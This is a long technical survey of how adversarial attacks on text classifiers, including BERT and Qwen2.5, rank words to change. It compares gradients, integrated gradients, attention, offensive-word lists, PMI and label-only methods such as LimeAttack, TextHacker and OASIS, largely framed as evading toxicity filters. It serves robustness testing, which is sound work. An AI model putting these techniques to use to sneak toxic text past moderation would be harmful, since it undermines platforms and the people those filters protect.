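The toy classifier's logit for "those people are stupid idiots" was

z = −2 + p + 4·(1 − (1 − s)(1 − i))

We can take derivatives if we let p, s and i take any value between 0 and 1. The derivative for "people" is 1. The derivatives for "stupid" and "idiots" are 4(1 − i) and 4(1 − s), which are both 0 because both words are fully present. Ranking by gradient therefore puts "people" first, as ranking by deletion did. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a similar example with two inputs, where the gradient is zero and removing either input leaves the output unchanged.

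Gradients can also miss important words that deletion would find. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, yet removing the input would lower the output from 1 to 0. A single strong insult could behave like this in a toxicity classifier. Making it slightly milder would not change the score, so its gradient would be zero, even though deleting it would make the comment harmless.

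### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with saturation by measuring the slope at many points. It starts from a baseline, an input meant to contain no information, and moves in a straight line to the real input. The score for one number x_k of the input, with x′_k as its baseline value, is

IG_k = (x_k − x′_k) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_k dα

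The integral is the average derivative along the line as α goes from 0 to 1. A word's score is the sum over all the numbers in its embedding.

For the toy text, the baseline is an empty input, and p, s and i rise together from 0 to 1. When all three have reached α, the derivative for "stupid" is 4(1 − α). It falls steadily from 4 to 0, so its average, and the word's score, is 2. "Idiots" also scores 2. The derivative for "people" is always 1, so it scores 1. The insults now rank first, and the scores add up to 5, the rise in the logit from −2 for the empty text to 3 for the full one. Integrated gradients always have this property, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

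Under completeness, interchangeable words share a fixed amount of credit. If the toy text had n insults and any one of them were enough for the 4 points, each would score 4/n. Three insults would score 1.33 each and still outrank "people", but with five, each would score 0.8 and "people" would rank first again. Even when the insults rank first, the toy classifier would resist TextFooler, which discards changes that don't help.

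The method needs a forward and a backward pass at every point on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. They advise checking the total and adding points if it is too far off. In the toy example, their approximation with 20 points gives each insult 1.9 instead of 2, so the total is 4.8, which is 4% too low. With 300 points, scoring a 20-word comment takes more passes than the 190 queries needed to try deleting each pair of its words.

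The starting point is also arbitrary. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings of all zeros for text, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, but they acknowledge that such an input corresponds to no real text. Others start from a placeholder, which may itself carry meaning. If the toy classifier treated the placeholder for each insult as half an insult, the path would start at s = i = 0.5. Each insult would then score only 0.5, and "people", which would still score 1, would rank first. Another problem is that most points along the path are mixtures that match no words.

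DeepLIFT, a method from Shrikumar and colleagues, needs less computation to compare an input with a baseline. It measures how the activity of each unit in the network differs between the two, and passes the differences back to the words in a single backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that it can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output on every input. This is a drawback for a robustness test, because an attack could try the words in a different order on two classifiers that behave identically.

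### Finding words planted in the training data

In theory, integrated gradients look better than the plain norm. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested both on models where they knew which words mattered. To three datasets, including Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, they added artificial examples in which invented tokens alone determined the label. Models trained on the expanded data classified almost every such text correctly, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. A good importance score should therefore rank the invented tokens first.

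The table shows the share of top places held by the invented tokens in the toxicity data. The label depended on a single token in one version and on the order of two tokens in the other. The LSTM is a recurrent network. Integrated gradients started from either zeros or a placeholder, and used the logit.

| Score | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
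| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Mean of the gradient's entries | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × embedding | 0.41 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | 0.41 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients from a placeholder | 0.69 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

For BERT, the simplest score was almost perfect and integrated gradients were much worse, while the reverse was true for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has connections that carry information past its layers unchanged. The second row shows the risk of filling the gap in TextBugger's formula by averaging the entries. Positive and negative entries can cancel, and on BERT this ruined a ranking that was accurate with the norm.

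Using the probability instead of the logit made little difference except for integrated gradients. This is expected with two labels, because at any one text the switch multiplies every word's gradient by the same number, F(1 − F), where F is the probability, so the ranking stays the same. Integrated gradients combines gradients along a path, and that number changes along the path, so some points get more weight than others. On BERT, with one token and the placeholder start, integrated gradients fell from 0.69 to between 0.27 and 0.28.

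These results are a good reason to use the norm when ranking words for a BERT-type toxicity classifier. They provide less evidence about saturation, because the artificial examples had either one decisive token or two that worked only together, never two that were each sufficient alone. The test therefore left out the harder case of a comment with several insults. Bastings and colleagues also ran each experiment on a single trained model.

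### What attention weights measure

Attention is a step in which a network mixes information from different words. It gives each word a weight between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1, and combines the words' vectors in those proportions:

mix = α_1h_1 + α_2h_2 + … + α_nh_n

Here h_t is the vector the network computes for position t, and α_t is its weight. The weights can look like importance scores because an ordinary forward pass produces them and they resemble percentages.

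An attention weight measures how much of a vector goes into the mix, not how much the vector affects the label. Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.7 and "idiots" a weight of 0.3. If the later layers add 0.1 to the toxicity logit for each full unit of "the" and 5 for each full unit of "idiots", the two words contribute 0.07 and 1.5, so "idiots" has more than 20 times the effect with less than half the weight. Earlier steps have also mixed information from neighbouring words into each vector, so it no longer represents only its own word.

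In BERT, it is also unclear which attention weights to use, since the basic version has 12 layers with 12 sets of weights each. Attention rollout, a popular way to combine them, averages the sets in each layer into one matrix A, then multiplies (A + I)/2 across all layers (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). Adding the identity matrix I accounts for information that bypasses the attention step. The result estimates how attention spreads from the input words through the whole network, but it leaves out what the other parts of each layer do with the information.

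### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing it should change the prediction. They tested both claims mainly on recurrent networks with a single attention step.

For the first, they compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On short movie reviews, attention and gradients had an average τ of about 0.4, so they put roughly 70% of word pairs in the same order. Attention and deletion averaged about 0.34. On posts about hockey and baseball, both figures were below 0.15. Gradients and deletion agreed considerably better. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before attention combined them, attention agreed with gradients much more closely, at about 0.69 on the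 movie reviews.

To test the second claim, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction the same, at 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. They concluded that highlighting the words with high attention can mislead people about what produced the output.

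Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the weights are part of a trained system, so replacing them by hand for one text at a time doesn't show that any real model would use the alternatives. They also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only possible one.

First, they made all the attention weights equal. On the two news datasets, performance hardly changed (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so those models didn't need attention, and altering it there proves little. Then they put the weights from a trained LSTM into a simple network that saw each word without its context. On long movie reviews, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the LSTM's. Weights from a model they had trained to attend to different words gave only 0.700. The original weights therefore contained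 useful information about the words that the alternatives lacked.

Much of this argument is about whether an explanation has to be unique, which doesn't matter to an attacker. An attacker ranking words needs to know whether changing a high-attention word changes the output, and the relevant evidence is Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with gradients and deletion. Wiegreffe and Pinter find that part convincing. But gradients and deletion both miss interchangeable words, which could explain some of their disagreement with attention. The same caution applies to a 2019 experiment by Serrano and Smith. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they set the highest attention weight to zero and often saw no change in the prediction. This would also happen if the word mattered but another word was enough to produce the same prediction.

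*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side of the debate. Recent experiments on transformers are more informative, and those on text mostly count against using attention alone. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) scored words for BERT classifiers of movie reviews and news, then masked either the top-ranked words or everything else and measured how the output changed. Attention alone did notably worse than methods that used gradients or repeated masking.

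Attention did much better when combined with gradients. Eggen and colleagues multiplied each weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, and discarded negative derivatives. This corrects the problem in the example of "the" and "idiots", because a large weight now counts only if changing it would affect the output. With the weights from the position BERT uses for classification, the combined score performed about as well as SHAP, an established method that masks many different combinations of words, and needed only one forward and one backward pass. *Reading Why* (2026) also found that attention multiplied by gradient gave the best ranking for a standard transformer, apart from trying every deletion.

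Some evidence from images favors attention over gradients. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), attention rollout scored 0.221 on a deletion test where lower is better. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, scored 0.492 on the same model, slightly worse than a random ranking at 0.480. So attention can beat a badly suited gradient method, but results for image patches may not carry over to words.

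Attention may be more useful for predicting which words people would choose. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to predict, from the attention in BERT's last layer, which words people would mark as the reason for a label. The training texts were movie reviews and sentences with grammatical errors, in which the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had marked the important words, guided by examples that people had marked. On hateful and offensive posts marked by people, the network's F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly chosen words, was 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best existing method. This shows that attention contains information about which words readers consider important, even in a task the network was not trained on. It is not evidence that BERT relied on those words, because the training rewarded agreement with Claude's choices and did not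 measure how BERT's output changed when the words changed.

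## Importance estimated without the target's scores: word lists, corpus statistics and substitute models

An attacker who can't compute deletion scores or gradients for the target classifier can prepare a list of word scores in advance from a dictionary of insults, a collection of labelled texts or another model. The attacker can then rank the words of a new comment by looking them up, without querying the target, but each word has the same score in every text. An attacker who sees the target's labels can also estimate scores for a particular text, though this takes more queries and some guesswork.

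### Lists of offensive words

An offensive lexicon is a list of words that its compilers consider offensive wherever they occur. A word on the list scores 1 and any other word scores 0. In "those people are stupid idiots", this ranks both insults above "people", which the toy classifier's deletion scores and gradients ranked first. The lexicon scores each word without using the classifier, so the presence of one insult doesn't lower the other's score.

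An attack can also change every listed word at once, without checking the label after each change. This would flip the toy classifier's label, which TextFooler fails to do.

A lexicon doesn't rank its words, so it is little help when a comment contains six of them and the attacker can change only two. It also misses insults made of ordinary words, such as "goldfish brains", and flags words like "donkey" in comments about the animal. For someone testing a classifier, the main drawback is that a lexicon can't reveal harmless words that the classifier wrongly relies on.

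### Counting words in labelled texts

Counting how often words occur in toxic and non-toxic texts produces a list without anyone deciding which words are insults. The table below uses an invented collection of 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 (10%) are toxic. That share is realistic, since 9.5% of the Wikipedia comments that *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) used to test classifiers are toxic.

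| Word | Comments with the word | Toxic comments with the word | Frequency ratio | PMI | Smoothed PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 8,000 | 800 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| you | 3,000 | 600 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| idiot | 100 | 90 | 81 | 3.17 | 3.05 |
| trombone | 1 | 1 | infinite | 3.32 | 0.86 |

Ranking words by their raw frequency in toxic comments puts "the" first, because it is common in all kinds of text. Even with the most common words removed, many other ordinary words still occur more often than any insult.

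A word's frequency ratio is the share of toxic comments that contain it divided by the share of other comments that do. "Idiot" occurs in 9% of the toxic comments and 0.11% of the others, so its ratio is 81. "The" occurs in 80% of both, so its ratio is 1.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) makes a similar comparison on a logarithmic scale:

PMI(w, toxic) = log₂(P(toxic | w) / P(toxic))

P(toxic | w) is the share of comments containing w that are toxic, and P(toxic) is the share of all comments that are toxic. A word unrelated to toxicity has a PMI of 0, and PMI rises by 1 each time P(toxic | w) doubles. For "idiot", PMI is log₂(0.9/0.1) = 3.17.

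"Trombone" scores higher, at log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32, although it appeared in only one comment, which could have been toxic for any reason. This is the highest possible PMI when 10% of comments are toxic, and every word found only in toxic comments gets it, whether the word occurred once or 500 times. A harmless word that occurs once has a 10% chance of being in a toxic comment, so if a collection contains 20,000 such words, about 2,000 of them will tie for the highest score.

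One remedy is to require a minimum count. If a word has nothing to do with toxicity, the chance that five comments containing it are all toxic is one in 100,000. But a minimum count also removes rare insults and unusual spellings, which a robustness test may well need to include.

Smoothing keeps rare words but pulls their scores towards the average. The last column of the table adds ten imaginary comments to each word's count, one of them toxic:

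P(toxic | w) ≈ (toxic comments with w + 1) / (comments with w + 10)

The estimate for "trombone" falls from 1 to 2/11, which lowers its PMI to 0.86. The PMI of "idiot" barely changes because its 100 real comments far outnumber the ten imaginary ones. The number of imaginary comments is a matter of judgement, and a larger number moves rare insults further down the list.

### The weights of a simple classifier

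PMI treats each word separately, so a harmless word can score highly because it often appears with offensive ones. If people mostly write "utter" in "utter idiot", most comments containing "utter" will be toxic, and its PMI will be nearly as high as that of "idiot".

A bag-of-words logistic regression considers all the words together. It counts the words in a text, ignores their order and computes

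z = b + β_1x_1 + β_2x_2 + …

Here x_w is the number of times word w occurs, β_w is its weight and b is a constant. The logit z gives the toxicity probability as in the toy classifier. Training chooses the weights that best predict the labels. Since "idiot" already accounts for most of the toxic comments containing "utter", "utter" gets little weight. Removing one occurrence of a word lowers this classifier's logit by exactly β_w in every text. For any other classifier, β_w only estimates the effect of removing the word.

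Kurita and colleagues used these weights to imitate an attacker who has public data but no access to the target's scores. They trained a logistic regression on 1.8 million labelled comments and took the 50,000 tokens with the largest positive weights as their toxic lexicon. English has fewer than 50,000 insults, so most of the list must be misspellings and ordinary words associated with toxic comments. Even so, the researchers found that it lacked some obviously toxic words.

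The attack disguised the listed words with small spelling changes and added distractors, which are repeated stretches of the comment's own unlisted words. The recall of a BERT classifier (the share of toxic comments it catches) fell from 0.914 to 0.597 on the Wikipedia comments and from 0.721 to 0.342 on a set of tweets. This is a serious weakness because the attack chose its changes without querying the target.

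The losses don't show how good the list was, because they combine the effects of the spelling changes and the distractors. The logistic regression classifier lost the most recall on both datasets, with a fall from 0.822 to 0.344 on the Wikipedia comments. This may be because the list suits the kind of model it came from, or because such a classifier can't recognise a misspelled word at all.

The attack also has to leave toxic comments toxic. Kurita and colleagues asked ten people to rate original and altered versions of 200 comments, without showing anyone both versions of the same comment. The original was rated more toxic 14% of the time, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. But half of the comments were non-toxic, so their ratings could not fall much. If all the drops were in the toxic half, the original would have been rated more toxic 28% of the time there.

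### Scoring a whole vocabulary with a model

A trained neural network can also supply a fixed list of word scores. The WordsWorth method gives the classifier each word by itself and uses the probability it outputs as the word's score. In the toy classifier, "stupid" and "idiots" each score 0.881, "people" scores 0.269, and "those" and "are" each score 0.119. Both insults rank first because each is scored without the other.

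WordsWorth needs probabilities, but only once per word. Scoring a vocabulary of 30,000 words takes 30,000 queries, as many as computing deletion scores for 1,500 comments of 20 words would take. After that, ranking the words in further comments takes no queries. An attacker who can't get the target's probabilities can run the method on their own model.

The method fails on words that are insulting only in combination. If the classifier reacts only to "goldfish" and "brains" together, each word alone scores the same as "those". Single words are also unlike the texts most classifiers are trained on, so some scores may be arbitrary.

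Marzban, Thomas and Crick (2021), in *Targeting the Most Important Words Across the Entire Corpus*, score the vocabulary by activation maximisation, which looks for the inputs that most strongly activate parts of a network. They train their own convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights (filters) along the text to detect patterns. A word's importance is the total activation it causes across all the filters:

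importance(w) = Σ_f Σ_s Σ_i |w_i · Filter_(f,s,i)|

In this formula, f runs over the filters, s over the word positions each filter covers, and i over the numbers in the word's embedding.

The absolute values discard the direction of each effect, so a word that strongly signals a harmless comment can score as high as an insult. They also make the formula simpler than it looks. It is equivalent to adding up the sizes of the embedding's entries, each multiplied by a constant that is the same for every word:

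importance(w) = Σ_i c_i|w_i|, where c_i = Σ_f Σ_s |Filter_(f,s,i)|

A word with the embedding (2, 1) therefore gets the same score as one with (−2, −1), regardless of which patterns the filters detect. The score could still be useful if training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, as Sundararajan and colleagues argue.

Marzban and colleagues compared their fixed word list with DeepWordBug's combined head and tail score, which they computed for each text using their own LSTM. They attacked three kinds of classifier by misspelling up to 40 words per text. On movie reviews, attacks using the score lowered accuracy more than attacks using the list, but the difference was less than 1%. On programming questions with 20 possible labels, attacks using the list lowered accuracy by 4.6% more. Choosing words for 40,000 texts took 164 seconds with the list and 6,323 seconds with the score.

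These results show that a fixed list can compete with scores computed for each text when both come from a substitute model, but they don't show how it would compare with deletion scores from the target itself. The movie-review list also did worse than choosing words at random when Marzban and colleagues used it on the programming questions. A toxicity list may transfer better, since insults are much the same on different sites. The attack by Kurita and colleagues reduced recall on tweets with a list drawn from other comments, but the distractors could explain part of the drop.

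Another way to build a global list is to average a word's gradient or deletion score over all the texts that contain it:

G(w) = (1/N_w) · Σ_x S(w, x)

N_w is the number of those texts and S(w, x) is the word's score in text x. Averaging can correct the scores of words that hide each other's effect. In the toy classifier, the logit's gradient for "stupid" is 4 when it is the only insult and 0 when "idiots" is also present. If "stupid" is the only insult in seven of ten comments and appears with "idiots" in the other three, its average gradient is 2.8. "People" always has a gradient of 1, so the global list ranks "stupid" above it even in comments where the gradient for "stupid" is 0. However, the average doesn't show that changing "stupid" alone would have no effect in those three comments.

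### What a fixed score leaves out

A word's fixed score doesn't depend on whether the writer uses the word as an insult, denies it or quotes it. In "he called me an idiot, the donkey", the writer quotes "idiot" and uses "donkey" as the insult, but most lists would still rank "idiot" first. In "you are not very bright", the rudeness depends on "not", which is so common in harmless comments that its PMI will be close to 0. A deletion score could detect the effect of "not" if the classifier handles negation correctly.

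This matters less if the target is itself a bag-of-words model. Such a model also ignores word order, so its own weights are a perfect guide to word importance. The more a classifier uses context, the less well a fixed list predicts its response to a particular comment.

### Why single deletions show so little in the labels

An attacker who sees only the target's labels can try to measure importance by deleting each word of the comment in turn and checking whether the label changes, but it usually doesn't. If deleting a word lowers the toxicity probability from 0.95 to 0.60, the attacker still sees "toxic". In the toy text, no single deletion changes the label, so all five words tie. The method works only for texts so close to the threshold that deleting one word changes the label.

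Removing several words at once changes the label more often, but the attacker then has to work out which of the missing words was responsible. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does this with LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions of any classifier. It ranks the words in a text of n words as follows.

1. The attacker makes n copies of the text and replaces a random selection of words in each with a mask token.
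2. The attacker sends the copies to the target and records the labels.
3. The attacker fits a linear model that predicts the label from which words are present: g = θ_0 + θ_1v_1 + … + θ_nv_n, where v_i is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is masked.
4. The attacker uses θ_i as the importance of word i and leaves out very common words.

The toy classifier shows why this can work. It labels a copy toxic whenever at least one insult remains. Suppose the attacker makes many copies and masks each word half the time. Every copy that keeps "stupid" is labeled toxic, but only half of those that lose it are, so the word's weight is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. "Idiots" also gets 0.5 and "people" gets 0. The attacker can therefore find both interchangeable insults from labels alone, while single deletions miss them even with full access to the probabilities.

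With only n copies, the result is much less reliable. The linear model has n + 1 unknowns and only n labels to determine them, so many sets of weights fit equally well. LimeAttack adds a penalty that favours models with fewer non-zero weights, which selects one set, but not necessarily the right one. For the toy text, the attacker would have five copies, and there is a 24% chance that none of them is missing both insults. Every label would then be "toxic", and the attacker would learn nothing.

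Anyone reimplementing the attack should also check its weighting formula. LIME is meant to give more weight to copies that resemble the original, but LimeAttack's printed formula gives the closest copies the smallest weights. The formula is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the cosine similarity, which rises to 1 for an identical copy. The error hardly matters with the printed σ of 25, because all the weights lie between 0.998 and 1 and the copies count almost equally.

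### How well LimeAttack's ranking works

Zhu and colleagues compared LIME's ranking with a random order, allowing up to 1,000 queries per text. LIME raised the success rate of attacks on BERT from 30.1% to 39.3% on movie reviews and from 32.1% to 36.5% on SST-2, a set of shorter sentences from reviews. The ranking helps, but most of the successes would have been possible without it.

They also replaced LIME with two more elaborate methods, SHAP and a decision tree. With 100 queries, the success rates of all three were within half a percentage point of each other. With 2,000 queries, SHAP and the decision tree did about two percentage points better than LIME. This suggests that the shortage of labels limits the ranking more than the choice of method.

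LIME has no advantage over deletion when the attacker can see the target's probabilities. Zhu and colleagues tested both rankings in an attack of this kind on movie-review classifiers. Against BERT, the attack changed 16.3% of the words with deletion and 17.4% with LIME, and deletion also changed slightly fewer words on the other two models. The reported attack success rates were nearly identical for the two rankings, at 8.2% and 8.1% on BERT, but these figures are almost certainly the classifier's accuracy after the attack. BERT's accuracy was similarly low when Jin and colleagues attacked it with TextFooler.

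On the other two models the corresponding figures were 1% or less. Attacks using either ranking succeeded on nearly every text, which left little room for one to outperform the other. The difference in words changed is more useful, and it supports using deletion when probabilities are available and LIME only when they aren't.

### Learning importance from an altered text

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gets more information from each label by starting its search from text that the classifier already mislabels. To produce this text, it replaces words with random synonyms until the label flips. The result usually contains far more changes than necessary, so the attack then tries to undo or replace some of them while keeping the wrong label. Undoing a change often brings the original label back, and this shows which words matter.

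The attack keeps a table of scores with a row for each position in the text and a column for each word that could go there. All the scores start at zero. At each step, the attack changes up to five of the altered words. If the label stays wrong, each new word gains 0.5 and the word it replaced loses 1, so the position's total falls by 0.5. If the original label returns, the signs reverse and the total rises by 0.5. The attack is then less likely to change positions with high totals.

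Suppose TextHacker has turned the toy text into "those folks are silly fools", and the toy classifier recognises none of the replacements. The logit is −2, so the label is non-toxic. Restoring "people" raises the logit to −1, which leaves the label unchanged and lowers that position's importance. Restoring "stupid" raises it to 2, which brings back the toxic label and increases that position's importance. The same happens with "idiots". TextHacker can therefore identify both insults, because either is enough for the toxic label when the other has been replaced. When it changes several words together, however, they all receive the same reward or penalty, so separating them may take many steps.

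Yu and colleagues tested the attack with and without the table on long movie reviews, with BERT as the target and a limit of 2,000 queries. The table raised the success rate from 79.6% to 81.5% and cut the share of words changed from 6.2% to 3.4%. The success rate changed little because the attack starts using the table's ranking only after the label has flipped. The ranking's main benefit is that the attack changes fewer words, which makes the altered texts more likely to keep their meaning.

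The attack also succeeded on 15 of 20 movie reviews sent to Amazon's commercial sentiment classifier, though 20 reviews are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

### Using a surrogate, or scoring words in groups

VIWHard ranks words without querying the target. According to Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, it uses a surrogate classifier, which the attacker can examine freely, to train a model to recognise important words. It then applies that model to each new text, which leaves the whole query budget for trying replacements. The ranking is useful only to the extent that the surrogate and the target rely on the same words.

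Liang and colleagues criticise both LimeAttack and VIWHard for scoring each word independently. Their own PivotAttack looks for a small group of words that keeps the label in place. The score of a group S is the probability that the label survives when S stays and the attacker masks other words at random:

p_S = P(label unchanged | S kept)

The attack starts with single words and adds one at a time until p_S passes a threshold. It saves queries by testing the most promising groups more often than the rest. In one movie review, "great" alone scored highest but fell short of the threshold, while "great" and "character" together passed it.

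This score measures whether the group is sufficient for the label, but changing a sufficient group may not flip the label. In the toy text, "stupid" alone qualifies as a group, yet changing it leaves the label the same. In such cases, PivotAttack continues with the other words in order of their scores. "Idiots" also has a score of 1, so it comes next.

When Liang and colleagues replaced the chosen group with a random one, the attack succeeded less often but still worked reasonably well. With 100 queries per text, its success rate against an LSTM fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on long business reviews and from 50.6% to 46% on short movie reviews.

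Ten people also compared the words chosen by PivotAttack and LimeAttack. They generally found PivotAttack's choices more reasonable and noted that LimeAttack often picked words such as "of". But LimeAttack is supposed to filter out very common words. Either the version in the study worked differently or its filter missed some, so the comparison may be unfair to LimeAttack.

Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. For LimeAttack against BERT on movie reviews with 100 queries, Liang and colleagues report a success rate of 40.1%, while Zhu and colleagues report 29.2%. That gap is larger than most differences between attacks within either paper.

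### Different attacks succeed on different texts

*OASIS*, published in August 2026, is the most recent work on label-only attacks and combines existing methods. Chen and colleagues observe that attacks with different search methods succeed on different texts, so a second attack can often succeed where the first has failed. There are 210 ways to choose and order three attacks from their set of seven. An automated search on 100 movie reviews, with BERT as the target, picked HQAAttack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. Like TextHacker, HQAAttack starts from an altered text. It then refines that text to stay closer to the original.

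The researchers then used this sequence on other datasets and models. It could make at most 1,000 queries per text and change at most 10% of the words. The table shows attack success rates on SST-2 against the language model Qwen2.5, either following written instructions or with additional training for the task.

| Attack | Instructions only | Trained for the task |
|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 47.2% | 22.9% |
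| VIWHard | 45.4% | 17.7% |
| TextHacker | 17.1% | 18.7% |
| HQAAttack | 18.5% | 37.5% |
| OASIS sequence | 48.7% | 42.0% |

LimeAttack succeeded more than twice as often as HQAAttack before the model was trained, and much less often afterwards. A tester who used only HQAAttack would conclude that training had made the model easier to attack, the opposite of what a tester would conclude from LimeAttack alone. The sequence had the highest success rate in both cases, but a combination that other researchers had put together by hand came close on the trained model, at 41.6%. One of the two parts of that combination is TextFooler, which normally uses probabilities.

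In the same paper, HQAAttack alone succeeded on 55.8% of the questions from Yahoo, but HQAAttack followed by two other strong attacks succeeded on only 49.5%. This is hard to explain, because the first attack in a sequence can use the full budget, so adding more attacks after it should never reduce the number of successes. Small differences, such as the one between HQAAttack's 55.8% and the OASIS sequence's 56.5% on the same questions, are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

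The datasets contained reviews, news and questions, so the best sequence could be different for toxic comments. The large reversals between attacks still matter for anyone testing a toxicity classifier through its labels. If one attack fails on a comment, the tester should try others with different search methods before counting the comment as robust.

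## How much the ranking contributes to an attack's success

Published attacks usually differ in their substitutes and constraints as well as their rankings, so comparing their success rates doesn't show how much the ranking contributes. A tester can measure that by running one attack several times on the same texts, with the same substitutes and constraints, and changing only the order in which it tries the words. One of these orders should be random. If the random order succeeds nearly as often as a ranking, the ranking adds little to the success rate, even if its top words look sensible.

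### A benchmark that includes a random order

Yoo and colleagues ran this test in 2020, attacking BERT and an LSTM on Yelp business reviews and on short movie reviews. They also attacked BERT on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other. They drew substitutes from three sources: each word's nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings, the synonym database WordNet, and HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic units. This makes 15 combinations of model, dataset and source.

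Within each combination, every attack had the same substitutes and constraints. A substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered text had to score at least 0.9 on a measure of similarity to the original. An attack could change each word only once but could make unlimited queries. The table shows the results for BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews.

| Order of words | Success, HowNet | Queries, HowNet | Words changed, HowNet | Success, WordNet | Queries, WordNet |
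|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking score | 92.3% | 344 | 4.7% | 55.3% | 232 |
| Deletion score | 91.9% | 364 | 5.1% | 54.3% | 238 |
| PWWS | 95.1% | 1,300 | 3.1% | 58.2% | 395 |
| Gradient norm | 77.6% | 189 | 5.6% | 53.7% | 94 |
| Random | 72.3% | 279 | 7.5% | 53.9% | 118 |

Masking beat the random order in all 15 combinations in the benchmark, but by a median of only 1.9 points. On the 500 movie reviews, that is about ten reviews. The gap was more than 5 points in only three combinations, all with HowNet, and the largest was 20 points.

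Ranking by gradient was less dependable. On SNLI with HowNet, attacks using it succeeded on 68.4% of the pairs, compared with 82.6% for the random order. Yoo and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the words with the largest gradients had substitutes that had little effect, like "daft" for "silly" in the earlier example.

The query counts make the weaker methods look more efficient than they are, because they are averages over successful attacks only. The random order's average of 279 leaves out the 28% of reviews on which it failed, which were probably the hardest. The average for masking leaves out only 8%.

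Ranking had a more consistent effect on the number of words changed. Yoo and colleagues compared this number on texts where every search method had succeeded. For a 150-word review, the HowNet figures come to about 11 changed words with the random order and seven with masking. The random order changed more words than masking in all nine combinations that used BERT. Order can also affect success when the attack may change every word, partly because each change uses up some of the permitted difference from the original, and a random order uses some of it on changes that barely lower the probability.

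### When the order matters

A simple calculation shows when a ranking is worth its cost. Suppose a text has n words with T acceptable substitutes each, and changing any one of m words is enough to flip the label. If the ranking puts one of those m words first, the attack needs n queries for scoring and T for substitutes:

n + T

A random order needs no scoring queries. On average, it reaches the first of the m words at position (n + 1)/(m + 1), so it needs about

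T · (n + 1)/(m + 1)

For a 20-word comment with ten substitutes per word and only one word that can flip the label, the ranked attack needs 30 queries and the random one needs 105. If the constraints leave only two substitutes per word, the attacks need 22 and 21 queries, so ranking doesn't reduce the number of queries. Nor does it help when there are ten substitutes per word but any of six words can flip the label, because both attacks then need 30 queries.

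The benchmark has a case similar to the one with few substitutes. When the substitutes for the Yelp reviews came from embeddings, attacking words in random order took 61 queries, compared with 187 when masking was used to rank them. The random order succeeded almost as often, on 29.9% of the reviews compared with 33.2% for masking.

The ranking matters far more when an attack can change only a limited number of words. Suppose it may change three words out of 20. If a single word is decisive, a random choice of three includes it 15% of the time. If the comment has two interchangeable insults and the attack has to change both, a random choice includes both only 1.6% of the time.

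This is why Jin and colleagues found a much larger effect when they removed the ranking from TextFooler's attack on BERT. They chose words at random but changed the same share of words as the normal attack.

| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | After attack, ranked | After attack, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

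When Jin and colleagues changed words at random, making no more changes than the ranked attack needed, the success rate on the movie reviews fell from 87% to 21%. Yoo and colleagues let the random attack continue past that point, and in their benchmark it was never more than 5 points behind masking when the target was BERT and the texts were movie reviews. Jin and colleagues conclude that the attack is ineffective without its ranking, but this is true only when the number of changes is limited.

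An attack can succeed fairly often even when it tries the least important words first. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), which introduced an attack that uses BERT to suggest substitutes, compares three orders on MNLI, a more varied set of sentence pairs. With the most important words first, the attack cut the target's accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9%, a success rate of about 91%, and changed 8.8% of the words. With a random order, accuracy fell to 20.2%, a success rate of about 76%, and the attack changed 12.2% of the words. With the least important words first, accuracy fell to 27.2%, a success rate of about 68%, and the attack changed 15.0% of the words. A worse order again meant more changes.

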